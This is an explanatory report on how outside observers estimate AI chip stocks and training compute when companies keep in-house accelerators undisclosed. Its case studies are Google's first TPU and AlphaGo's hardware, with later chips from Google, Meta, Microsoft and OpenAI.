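# Undisclosed in-house AI chips and what outside observers can know about frontier compute

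## What outsiders try to measure and what traces they have

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Training a model and answering its users both take enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, so AI companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Epoch AI is a research group whose public databases of models, chips and data centers are the starting point for many outside estimates of AI hardware.

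Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, and an owner's compute stock is the combined computing power of all the accelerators it holds. Forecasters extend the trend in training compute to guess at future models. Some laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. But AI companies usually keep their models' training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's partial disclosure of its own.

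### Why an unsold chip is hard to count

Several companies design accelerators, but one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones. Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which are accelerators that anyone can buy, with an export license where one is required. Google and Amazon design in-house accelerators mainly for their own data centers, though both also rent out time on them.

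Merchant chips are sold, so outsiders can estimate their volume from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch does this for Nvidia. Epoch takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models with the help of Nvidia's earnings commentary, and divides by prices that journalists and analysts have reported. The estimates could be checked against shipment totals that Nvidia's chief executive gave for two chip generations in late 2025. They were about 8 percent too high for one and 15 percent too low for the other. The 8 percent result is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch had already adjusted its price assumptions slightly toward that same disclosure.

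When Google puts a TPU into its own data center, nobody buys the chip, so analysts have no sales revenue to divide by a price to estimate the number of chips, and journalists have no customer to ask what they paid. The cost is included in Google's capital expenditure, which the company does not consistently split between AI and everything else. Cloud customers who rent TPUs can report what they pay per hour, but analysts can infer little from that about how many chips the data center holds.

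Outside observers are left with indirect evidence. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into manufacturable chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom is a listed company that publishes its accounts, so You et al. estimate Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and divide it by an estimated chip price. They model that price from the cost of silicon, memory and packaging plus a guessed profit margin. Amazon owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and pays its outside design partners much less, so for Amazon they start from satellite images of two large campuses and the company's statements about them. For Huawei, they compile other analysts' figures.

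The distinction between in-house and merchant chips is becoming less clear, since Google and Broadcom have decided to sell TPUs directly to companies such as Anthropic. This should leave more traces of the chips sold, though not of those Google keeps.

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them is close to useless without their types, so they need a common measure before anyone can add them up. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. You et al. use the peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, an old TPU v3 counts as 0.06 of an H100, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 count as 2 million.

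### From first use to disclosure

Seen from outside, a chip's life has six stages. The first is design, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It ends when the designer sends the physical layout files to a chip factory. The second stage is production. The third is deployment, when the chips go into servers and start work, after a delay that outsiders mostly cannot see. You and colleagues warn that their AMD and TPU figures count chips made or sold, which may not be running yet. The fourth stage is the announcement, when the owner publicly confirms that the chip exists. The fifth is a technical paper or specification sheet that gives the chip's architecture and rated speed. The last is disclosure of how many chips the owner has made or installed, which never happens for many in-house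 chips; Google, for example, does not publish its TPU volumes.

The stages need not come in that order. Google was using its first TPU in 2015, before it disclosed the chip publicly, and You and colleagues date meaningful production of the TPU v5e to several months before its announcement in August 2023. It is normal for production to start before an announcement, since a company needs stock before it can offer a product. For outside estimates, the important question is how long the chips do real work while the facts about them stay private.

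Disclosure lag is the time between first use of a chip or model and publication of the facts an outsider needs to estimate its compute. The length of the lag depends on which of three separate unknowns the outsider is trying to resolve.

Outsiders try to find out whether a chip exists, which an announcement settles. Until then, analysts who add up the world's compute stock leave the chip out and include no error bar for it. Inspections that start from a register have the same problem because they cover only declared chips, meaning those whose existence and location someone has reported to whoever checks compliance.

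Outsiders also try to estimate how many chips are running. Announcements don't help with this, and technical papers help only a little, because a paper may describe one large system without giving the number of such systems the company has built. Estimates from supplier accounts or satellite images can narrow the range even when the company doesn't disclose the number.

Outsiders also try to measure how much computation a given model used. Compute thresholds refer to this quantity, and even a perfect count of chips would not determine it. Suppose an outsider knew that a company owned 100,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them trained one model for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of rated speed, that model would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a quarter of them did so for 30 days while the rest served customers and ran experiments, it would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁵. The first figure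 is above a threshold of 10²⁶ and the second is well below it. A company's stock of chips sets only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, and that limit is often far above the actual amount.

Company publications tend to blur these questions. A developer may write that it trains on TPUs, or on a mixture of TPUs and GPUs, and leave readers with the impression that it has disclosed its hardware. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about training their language models, uses a stricter checklist. A developer earns the point only if it states both the type and the amount of hardware used for the model in question, not just the hardware it generally uses.

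### Three ways to estimate a training run

Outsiders need to estimate training compute only when the developer doesn't report it directly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of notable models, describes three methods. Two of them, estimating from hardware and counting operations, were already in an older Epoch AI guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The third infers compute from benchmark scores, for models about which the developer has published almost nothing.

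The hardware method multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × training time × rated speed × utilization

The number of chips and the time they run are often reported as a single product, in "chip-days". Rated speed is the manufacturer's peak figure, and it depends on the number format, the precision in which the chip computes. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so a chip that supports the 8-bit format FP8 is rated about twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit BF16. Utilization is the share of rated speed that a real run achieves. Memory bottlenecks and network delays keep it far below 100 percent, and Epoch gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large distributed runs.

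When the chip type is unknown, outsiders lack the rated speed they need to estimate compute, even if the number of chips has leaked and the duration is public. Epoch's fallback is to infer the chip from the institution and the year, on the basis that a Google model, for example, probably ran on that year's TPU. This is reasonable for announced chips, but an unannounced chip isn't among the analyst's options, so the analyst will usually choose an older, slower one. Epoch finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, so a guess two years out of date would make the estimate too low by a factor of roughly 2.6.

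Not knowing the chip's specifications also makes other terms in the estimate uncertain. Outsiders don't know which number formats the chip supports, and the usual range for utilization comes from experience with other hardware. Estimating the number of chips from electricity use is difficult too. An analyst who knows how much power a site draws can get a rough count by dividing it by the power rating of one chip, plus an allowance for cooling and other equipment. But another page titled *Estimation*, which documents Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, lists Google's TPU v5p among the chips for which Epoch found no power rating, even though Google had announced that chip. When Epoch knows a cluster's power but not its chips, it sometimes assumes the computing speed per watt of the most likely chip and marks the entry as less certain.

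Counting operations avoids the hardware entirely. For a language model the formula is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on, counted again each time the developer repeats them. The six has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, the backward pass, costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, only those active ones count.

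Epoch prefers this method when it has the inputs, because it doesn't have to guess utilization. The method is also useful when the chips are secret, since the number of operations depends on the model's parameters and training tokens, not on the hardware it ran on. But the inputs have become scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. The operation count is calculated entirely from parameters and dataset size, and duration is one of the four terms in the hardware method. Outsiders can still estimate training compute independently, as the report says, but for these models they have much less information to work from than they did in 2020.

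The remaining evidence is benchmark scores. Epoch takes models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute. It then uses the curves to estimate how much training compute would typically produce a given model's scores. Epoch combines many benchmarks, tests the fit on held-out results, and includes what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

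Estimating compute from benchmark scores requires no chip, parameter count or duration. Unlike the other methods, it assumes that the unknown model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, keeps rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that is even roughly right, a curve fitted to last year's models will assign this year's model several times more compute than it used. Epoch tries to limit the problem by fitting only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. However, outsiders can't directly see whether one laboratory has pulled ahead of the rest in efficiency, and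 if one has, the method will overestimate its compute. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

### A worked example: ImageGPT

In 2020 OpenAI trained a family of models called ImageGPT, or iGPT, which predict images pixel by pixel in the way a language model predicts words. OpenAI's *Image GPT* gives the cost of one of them, iGPT-L, as roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia GPU of the time. The post does not give the number format. Epoch assumes 16-bit arithmetic, since a major company was doing the training in 2020, takes the V100's rated speed in that format as 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and sets utilization at 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

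2,500 V100-days × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI published enough about iGPT-L to try the operation count as well. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, lists 1,362 million parameters and a million training steps of 128 images each. At the lowest resolution, 32 by 32, an image is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, between a seventh and an eighth of the hardware estimate. OpenAI also trained iGPT-L at 48 by 48, and its post does not make clear which version took the 2,500 V100-days.

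| Method and assumptions for iGPT-L | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hardware: 16-bit, utilization 0.5 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Hardware: 16-bit, utilization 0.3 (Epoch's estimate) | 8.1 × 10²¹ |
| Hardware: 32-bit, utilization 0.3 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| Operation count: 48 × 48 images | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Operation count: 32 × 32 images | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

The 32-bit row uses the V100's single-precision speed, which NVIDIA (2019) lists as 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, an eighth of the figure Epoch used. This brings the hardware estimate down almost exactly to the lower operation count. Training in 32-bit or a utilization of 4 percent would close the gap equally well, so the match doesn't show that Epoch guessed the format wrong.

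It is also unclear which chips were used, even though this was a fairly open release and OpenAI had little reason to hide anything about the run. Chen and colleagues describe their computing resources as 2,048 TPU cores, and TPUs are Google's chips. The "V100-days" may therefore be a conversion, made so that readers could compare the compute with that of other models. If so, an estimate based on the V100's rated speed depends on a conversion rate that OpenAI did not publish.

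### How wrong an estimate can be

Epoch gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90 percent confidence interval. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A single label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three.

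An entry is Confident if the developer reported the figures, or if they follow from reported facts without assumptions. It can also be Confident when only utilization is unknown, because the plausible range of 0.3 to 0.5 changes the estimate by less than a factor of 2.

More ambiguity may lower an entry's rating to Likely. Epoch's example is MedBERT, which trained for one week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and that alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. The same details are missing for ImageGPT, whose two estimates at the lowest resolution differ by a factor of between 7 and 8, too much for Confident but within the range for Likely.

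Speculative entries rest almost entirely on credible ranges for things the developer has not reported, such as training time and hardware. GPT-4 is one of them, because Epoch relied on secondhand reports about how long OpenAI trained it and on what hardware. A model trained on an undisclosed in-house accelerator will normally be Speculative too, unless its developer publishes parameter and token counts, because outsiders who don't know the chip type don't know its rated speed or number format either. A Speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP has a 90 percent interval from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

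## Google's first TPU and the hardware behind AlphaGo

Google ran its first TPU for more than a year before announcing the chip. During that time, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, used TPUs in its closely watched March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Google and DeepMind later published much of what outsiders hadn't known, so we can compare what journalists wrote during the match with the hardware AlphaGo ran on.

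### From a projection in 2013 to a chip in 2015

Google's engineers discussed special hardware for their data centers as early as 2006, according to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, their paper on the chip. They decided against it because the few programs that could use it could also run on spare capacity at almost no cost. They reconsidered in 2013, after projecting that Google's data centers would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day and Google recognized their speech with neural networks. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, quoted by Gartenberg (2024) in *TPU transformation*, recalls that the new load would have taken basically all the computing power the company had.

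Google's own accounts differ on when the need for the TPU arose. Jouppi (2017), in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*, dates it to "about six years ago", which would be 2011, but the paper he released the same day gives 2013.

Google then started an urgent project to design a chip for inference, which means running an already trained model, and bought GPUs for training. The engineers wanted the new chip to do ten times as much inference per dollar as a GPU. They first tried FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, but dropped them because the FPGAs of the time could not compete with GPUs.

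Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. Sato and Young (2017) point out in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* that custom chips usually take several years. Google was still hiring the team while the chip was being designed, and it shipped the first silicon without corrections. Jouppi (2016) adds in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that the chips were running real applications at speed within 22 days of the first tested silicon.

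Google announced the TPU in Jouppi's post of 18 May 2016. He called it the result of a "stealthy project" and wrote that Google had been running the chips for more than a year, so they were first used before mid-May 2015. The technical paper followed on 5 April 2017, about two years after deployment.

### How the chip works

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, or parameters, and adds up the results. The TPU does this in a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each with one multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers and one adder. The chip first loads a weight into every cell. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. The finished sums leave at the bottom of the grid.

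Engineers call this a systolic array, because data moves through it in waves, as the heart pumps blood. The chip reads an input from memory once and uses it in many cells, which saves energy because reading from memory takes much more energy than arithmetic does.

Sato and Young's figures give the rated speed:

65,536 cells × 700 million ticks per second × 2 operations (one multiplication, one addition) = 92 × 10¹² operations per second

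These are integer operations, not FLOP (floating-point operations). Before a model runs on a TPU, software rounds its weights to 8-bit integers, and the answers usually stay accurate enough. In 2017 virtually all training still used floating-point numbers, because training adjusts the weights in steps too small for such coarse rounding, so Google trained its models on other machines. In *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture*, Jouppi described the TPU to The Next Platform as an inference chip for models that Google had trained on CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs. Including first-generation TPUs in an estimate of Google's training capacity would therefore have made the estimate worse, even if an outsider had counted every one.

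### The comparison with a CPU and a GPU

Jouppi and colleagues tested the chip on six neural networks that represented 95 percent of the TPUs' workload. They compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with Nvidia's K80, a GPU card that carries two dies, or separate pieces of silicon. Google had both in its data centers in 2015. The speeds below are per die.

| Network | Share of TPU work | TPU speed relative to Haswell | TPU speed relative to K80 | Operations per second achieved on the TPU (rated: 92 × 10¹²) |
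|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, 5 layers | 61% with the next | 41.0 | 16.7 | 12.3 × 10¹² |
| Multilayer perceptron, 4 layers | | 18.5 | 60.0 | 9.7 × 10¹² |
| LSTM, 58 layers | 29% with the next | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| LSTM, 56 layers | | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Convolutional, 16 layers | 5% with the next | 40.3 | 25.4 | 86.0 × 10¹² |
| Convolutional, 89 layers | | 71.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 × 10¹² |

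Perceptrons are the simplest layered networks, LSTMs handle sequences such as speech and text, and convolutional networks handle images and, in AlphaGo's case, board positions. Google's main claim was that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips. Those numbers are averages weighted by how much each type of network was used. The TPU averaged 15.3 times the speed of the K80 and 29.2 times the speed of the Haswell, but it had almost no advantage on one of the LSTMs.

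Much of the TPU's lead over CPUs and GPUs came from a limit on response time. For the most demanding user-facing services, 99 percent of answers had to arrive within about 7 milliseconds. CPUs and GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests together, but waiting to collect a large batch would take too long. Within the limit, the CPU reached 42 percent of its maximum throughput on the five-layer perceptron, the GPU 37 percent, and the TPU 80 percent.

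The claim that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt excludes the power used by the chip's server. With the server included, the weighted averages fall to 16 times the K80's work per watt and 34 times the Haswell's.

The CPU was also at a disadvantage because it ran its networks in floating-point arithmetic, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. When the engineers converted one network to 8-bit integers on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. They write that if all six networks had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

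Commenters on The Next Platform's article objected that the K80 was already old. Jouppi and colleagues had considered only server-class machines available in 2015 with error-protected memory, which ruled out some newer GPUs. That is a fair basis for judging Google's decision to build the chip, but it is less useful for judging how far ahead Google was when the paper came out. By then Nvidia had the P40, rated at 47 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's speed, though it used several times the power.

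The last column of the table matters most for estimating compute from outside. Across the six networks, the TPU averaged 21.4 × 10¹² operations per second, or 23 percent of its rated speed, mainly because it spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Someone who knew only the rated speed would have overestimated typical output by a factor of about four, and output on the slowest LSTM by a factor of 33.

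### What the technical paper left out

Jouppi and colleagues gave the share of deployed TPUs that worked on each type of network in July 2016, but not how many were deployed. Citing business reasons, they also withheld what Google paid for its chips and any data that would reveal the price, so they compared the chips by power consumption instead of cost. They gave the TPU's silicon area, a basic input for estimating manufacturing cost, only as no more than half that of the Haswell.

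In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) incidentally reported that one experiment used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, which set a lower limit on how many Google had built. The actual scale became public in July 2024, nine years after deployment, when Gartenberg quoted the hardware engineer Andy Swing as saying that Google had expected to build under 10,000 and ended up building over 100,000.

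So the best public lower limit was too low by a factor of at least 20. Google's own early plan was too low by a factor of at least 10, and an outsider with a leaked copy of it would have been badly wrong too. On the paper's weighted average, 100,000 TPUs could do the neural-network inference of about 2.9 million Haswell processors. (Swing's number is chips built, not chips running.)

### What AlphaGo ran on

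AlphaGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. One neural network picks out promising moves and another estimates who is winning. Running either network is inference, so faster inference chips let the program examine more positions in the time it has.

DeepMind described AlphaGo in January 2016 in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016). One version ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and another ran across many machines with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. DeepMind also tested how playing strength grew with hardware, using up to 280 GPUs.

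AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March 2016 (Hassabis, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016). DeepMind's next *Nature* paper on Go, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017), lists the hardware used for that match and for later versions. It names each version after its opponent or its method and rates its strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

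| Version | Result | Chips used for playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games against top professionals, by January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Journalists covering the Lee match had only the January paper to rely on, and its hardware figures, though real, did not apply to the program that played Lee. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*, published after the first game, gave 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. *The Economist* gave 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, the largest setup in DeepMind's scaling tests. After the match, Android Authority still described the hardware as CPUs and GPUs.

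The press figure of 176 GPUs overstated the number of chips, which was 48 TPUs, by nearly four times, but it probably understated the computing power. The TPU paper tested two convolutional networks, one of them AlphaGo's, and a TPU ran each at least 25 times as fast as a K80 die did. If DeepMind's GPUs were K80 dies, 48 TPUs could evaluate positions about as fast as 1,200 of them, or about seven times as fast as 176.

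DeepMind did not name the GPU model in these results, but it was likely the K80. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the rated power of AlphaGo Fan's hardware at over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's at about 10,000. The TPU paper rates a server with eight K80 dies at 1,838 watts and one with four TPUs at 861. Twenty-two of those GPU servers, enough for 176 dies, come to 40,436 watts, and twelve TPU servers come to 10,332. Both totals are close to the chart's figures.

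The factor of seven is rough because the engineers measured it under their own time limits, not during a game of Go. Accounts of the match often say that AlphaGo had about as much computing power against Lee as against Fan Hui. That fits poorly with these measurements, unless the search left the TPUs idle much of the time.

The mistake also affected how people could explain AlphaGo's gain of almost 600 Elo points between October and March. Anyone who believed that the hardware had stayed the same would have attributed the whole gain to better networks. Some of it presumably came from the TPUs, which according to Jouppi's announcement let AlphaGo "think" much faster and look further ahead, but probably not most of it. In DeepMind's scaling tests, going from 64 to 280 GPUs added only about 230 points, and the last step, from 176 to 280, added fewer than 30.

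The May announcement led to the opposite error. Google told reporters that the TPU had been the "secret sauce for AlphaGo in Korea". *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (Sverdlik, 2016) quoted this, but opened with the October 2015 match and implied that TPUs had powered that match too. It ran on GPUs, although Google already had TPUs in its data centers.

### Playing and training are different jobs

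DeepMind used the 48 TPUs to play the games against Lee, not to train AlphaGo's networks. AlphaGo ran on 176 GPUs when it played Fan Hui, but its position-judging network had been trained on 50 GPUs for a week. An analyst who estimated training compute from the match hardware would have started with the wrong number of chips and, for the Lee match, with a type of chip that was not built for training.

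The same caution applies to AlphaGo Zero, which played on four TPUs. Its developers trained its networks on GPUs, according to a footnote in the December 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues.

That paper introduced AlphaZero, a version that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Inference and training are harder to separate in this case. The 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated practice games by running the current network to choose moves, which is inference, and never updated the network's weights. A separate group of 64 second-generation TPUs, which can train, used the finished games to adjust those weights. Anyone estimating the compute behind AlphaZero has to include both groups, since the practice games were its training data.

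### What an observer could have known before May 2016

There were signs that Google was designing chips. The Register's *CONFIRMED*, published on announcement day, called the effort "long-rumoured" and mentioned job advertisements for silicon designers. Jouppi, one of the main architects of the MIPS processor, had joined Google by early 2014. In 2015 one of the TPU's engineers gave a talk on full-chip simulation at a conference for users of chip-design software.

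Outsiders could not tell from the rumors and job advertisements what kind of chip it was or whether one had gone into service. The Register thought some of the advertisements might be for a custom CPU, and even after Google announced the TPU, the publication did not think it explained all of them.

Patent applications would have been more specific, but in the US they normally become public only 18 months after the first filing. Jouppi and colleagues list six from 2015, with titles such as "Neural Network Processor" and "Prefetching Weights for a Neural Network Processor", so even one filed on 1 January that year would have stayed private until July 2016.

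Physical evidence would not have helped much either. Google built the TPU as a card that fits into a hard-disk slot in its existing servers, so a satellite image would not have shown it. An electricity bill would not have revealed it, because a busy server with four TPUs drew 384 watts in the engineers' tests, less than the 455 watts of a busy Haswell server without them. Google had built the TPU to avoid having to double its data centers, so its success meant there was less new construction for an observer to see.

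An attentive outsider could therefore have concluded in early 2016 that Google was probably designing its own chip, perhaps for AI, but had no good way to find out that the chip was already in use, how fast it was, or that AlphaGo was running on it during the match in Seoul.

Jouppi gave no reason for the secrecy in his announcement, so what Google gained from it is partly guesswork, but the clearest gain was time. A competitor who started designing on the day of the announcement and matched Google's 15-month pace would have had a chip in August 2017. By then Google had announced the second generation, which its engineers had begun to plan in late 2014, while the first was still in production. Google also kept the details of the architecture private for almost a year after the announcement, which would have slowed anyone who wanted to copy it.

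By May 2016 Google also had reasons to disclose the TPU. It was trying to sell machine learning through its cloud business, and Jouppi's post promised developers access to the same infrastructure. The announcement may have helped with recruiting too. Zak Stone, who joined Google just afterward, told Gartenberg he knew then that Google had to find a way to offer TPUs to cloud customers, and he later founded the program that did so.

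## When later chips were announced: Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google ran its first TPU for more than a year before announcing it, and for about two years before explaining how it worked. The company kept roughly to that schedule for several years and then gave it up. OpenAI announced, named and benchmarked its first chip, Jalapeño, before putting it into service.

The table gives dates for eight later chips. The production dates for Google's TPUs come from Epoch AI, and several entries for Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia chips come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Most of the others are the dates of the companies' own publications. A dash marks a date or figure left open and does not mean the company has kept it secret.

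| Chip | First deployment | First press report | Announcement | Technical paper or talk | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i | Early 2020 | — | — | June 2021 | Google publishes none |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | — | May 2021 | April 2023 | Google publishes none |
| TPU v5e | — (in volume production by February–April 2023) | — | August 2023 | — | Google publishes none |
| MTIA, first generation | — | — | May 2023 | June 2023 | "Hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips in all by 2026 |
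| MTIA 300 | Due by 2027 | — | March 2026 | — | — |
| Maia 100 | — (reportedly never at scale) | April 2023 | November 2023 | August 2024 | — |
| Maia 200 | January 2026 | — | January 2026 | — | — |
| Jalapeño | Planned by end of 2026 | By September 2025 | October 2025 (project), June 2026 (chip) | August 2026 | No count; 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 |

### Google's change of practice

Google acknowledged the v4 early but took years to describe it in full. It had the chip running in 2020 and entered it in an industry speed test that July, but did not publish its full paper until April 2023. By then Broadcom was already making the next generation. Epoch AI puts the first meaningful volume of the v5e in Broadcom's second fiscal quarter of 2023, which ran roughly from February to April.

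Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *TPUv7*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google used to announce a TPU after the next generation was already being deployed, but now does so as the chip goes into production. They mention the change while explaining why recent TPUs compare so much better with Nvidia's chips than earlier ones did. A chip announced two years late looks slow beside whatever Nvidia is selling by then. Because Google now announces its chips sooner, a plot of TPU speed against announcement date shows a sharper improvement than Google's engineers achieved. Some of the improvement was real, though. The v6e, also called Trillium, has twice the peak speed of the v5p on a similar area of silicon made with the same manufacturing process.

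The v5e came in the middle of this change. Google offered it to cloud customers as a preview in August 2023, about four to six months after volume production began. That delay was much shorter than the v4's, but Google could still have been installing v5e chips during those months that outside estimates did not include.

With more recent chips, the announcement has come first. Google announced its seventh generation, Ironwood, in April 2025. Production started in the second half of that year, and the cloud preview followed in November. Google presented the eighth generation on 22 April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026). Broadcom began production shipments of one version, the TPU 8i, in the quarter that ended on 2 August, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

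Early announcements can lack detail. On the day Google announced Ironwood, The Next Platform complained in *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) that it had to piece together the specifications from blog posts and remarks and guess the rest, as it had with Trillium a year earlier. Google usually fills in the details when customers can rent the chip. Outsiders therefore learned of Ironwood before it could matter to their estimates, and got a proper description around the time it started to matter.

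### Meta and Microsoft

An announced chip may be little used. Microsoft presented Maia 100 in November 2023 as its own AI accelerator, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company had designed it more for image processing than for generative AI and never ran production AI services on it at scale. An analyst who had added a plausible number of Maia 100s to Microsoft's compute stock would have overestimated the compute behind its AI services, whereas Google's secrecy in 2015 could have led analysts to underestimate Google's compute.

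Microsoft put Maia 200 into service in January 2026 and announced it at about the same time. The chip was about six months late, partly because OpenAI had asked for design changes. It runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Microsoft's Copilot from a data center in Des Moines.

Meta has announced more of its future chips than Microsoft has. In March 2026 it published a roadmap of four new MTIA generations, from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, for deployment through 2027. It has also deployed "hundreds of thousands" of earlier MTIA chips for Facebook and Instagram, a phrase that could mean 200,000 or 900,000.

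Meta's reported spending with Broadcom, about $987 million in 2024, provides a rough check on that figure. At $2,700 a chip, Epoch AI's estimate of what Google paid for a v5e, that money would have bought about 370,000 chips, which is within the range Meta gave. However, Meta's price may have been quite different, and the spending may have covered other things.

Even an exact chip count would soon stop being a useful measure of computing power, because Tom's Hardware reports that the MTIA 500 has 25 times the computing power of the MTIA 300. Analysts also disagree on how seriously to take the program. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, another SemiAnalysis study, that Meta's and Microsoft's chip efforts have not got off the ground despite years of work. That is hard to reconcile with hundreds of thousands of chips in service, unless they are comparing those chips with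 the others Meta buys. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy "millions" of Nvidia chips.

### Jalapeño: announced before it was finished

OpenAI started designing Jalapeño in mid-2024, according to Shan and colleagues. The press had reported the main details by 5 September 2025, when TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025) summarized them. Richard Ho, formerly of Google's TPU team, was leading about 40 engineers on an inference chip that TSMC would make on its 3-nanometer process, with mass production planned for 2026. Most of this proved right, though mass production has slipped to 2027.

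Broadcom had mentioned a large, unnamed new customer, and reporters took OpenAI to be the customer behind the $10 billion order. Broadcom's semiconductor president later joked on television that OpenAI had not given him that order yet. Patel and colleagues identify the customer as Anthropic, which was buying about $10 billion worth of finished racks of Google's Ironwood chips. If they are right, an analyst who estimated the number of OpenAI chips from the order would have had the wrong owner and the wrong chip, even though OpenAI's chip was real.

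OpenAI and Broadcom officially announced the project on 13 October 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) reported that they planned to deploy 10 gigawatts of hardware over four years. The design was not yet complete; Shan and colleagues date the tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the factory, to November.

The companies unveiled the chip itself on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that engineering samples were running in the lab at their intended speed and power, that the chip would first be deployed by the end of the year, and that it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from when the team was hired. The longer figure is more useful to an outsider trying to guess when a rival's chip might appear.

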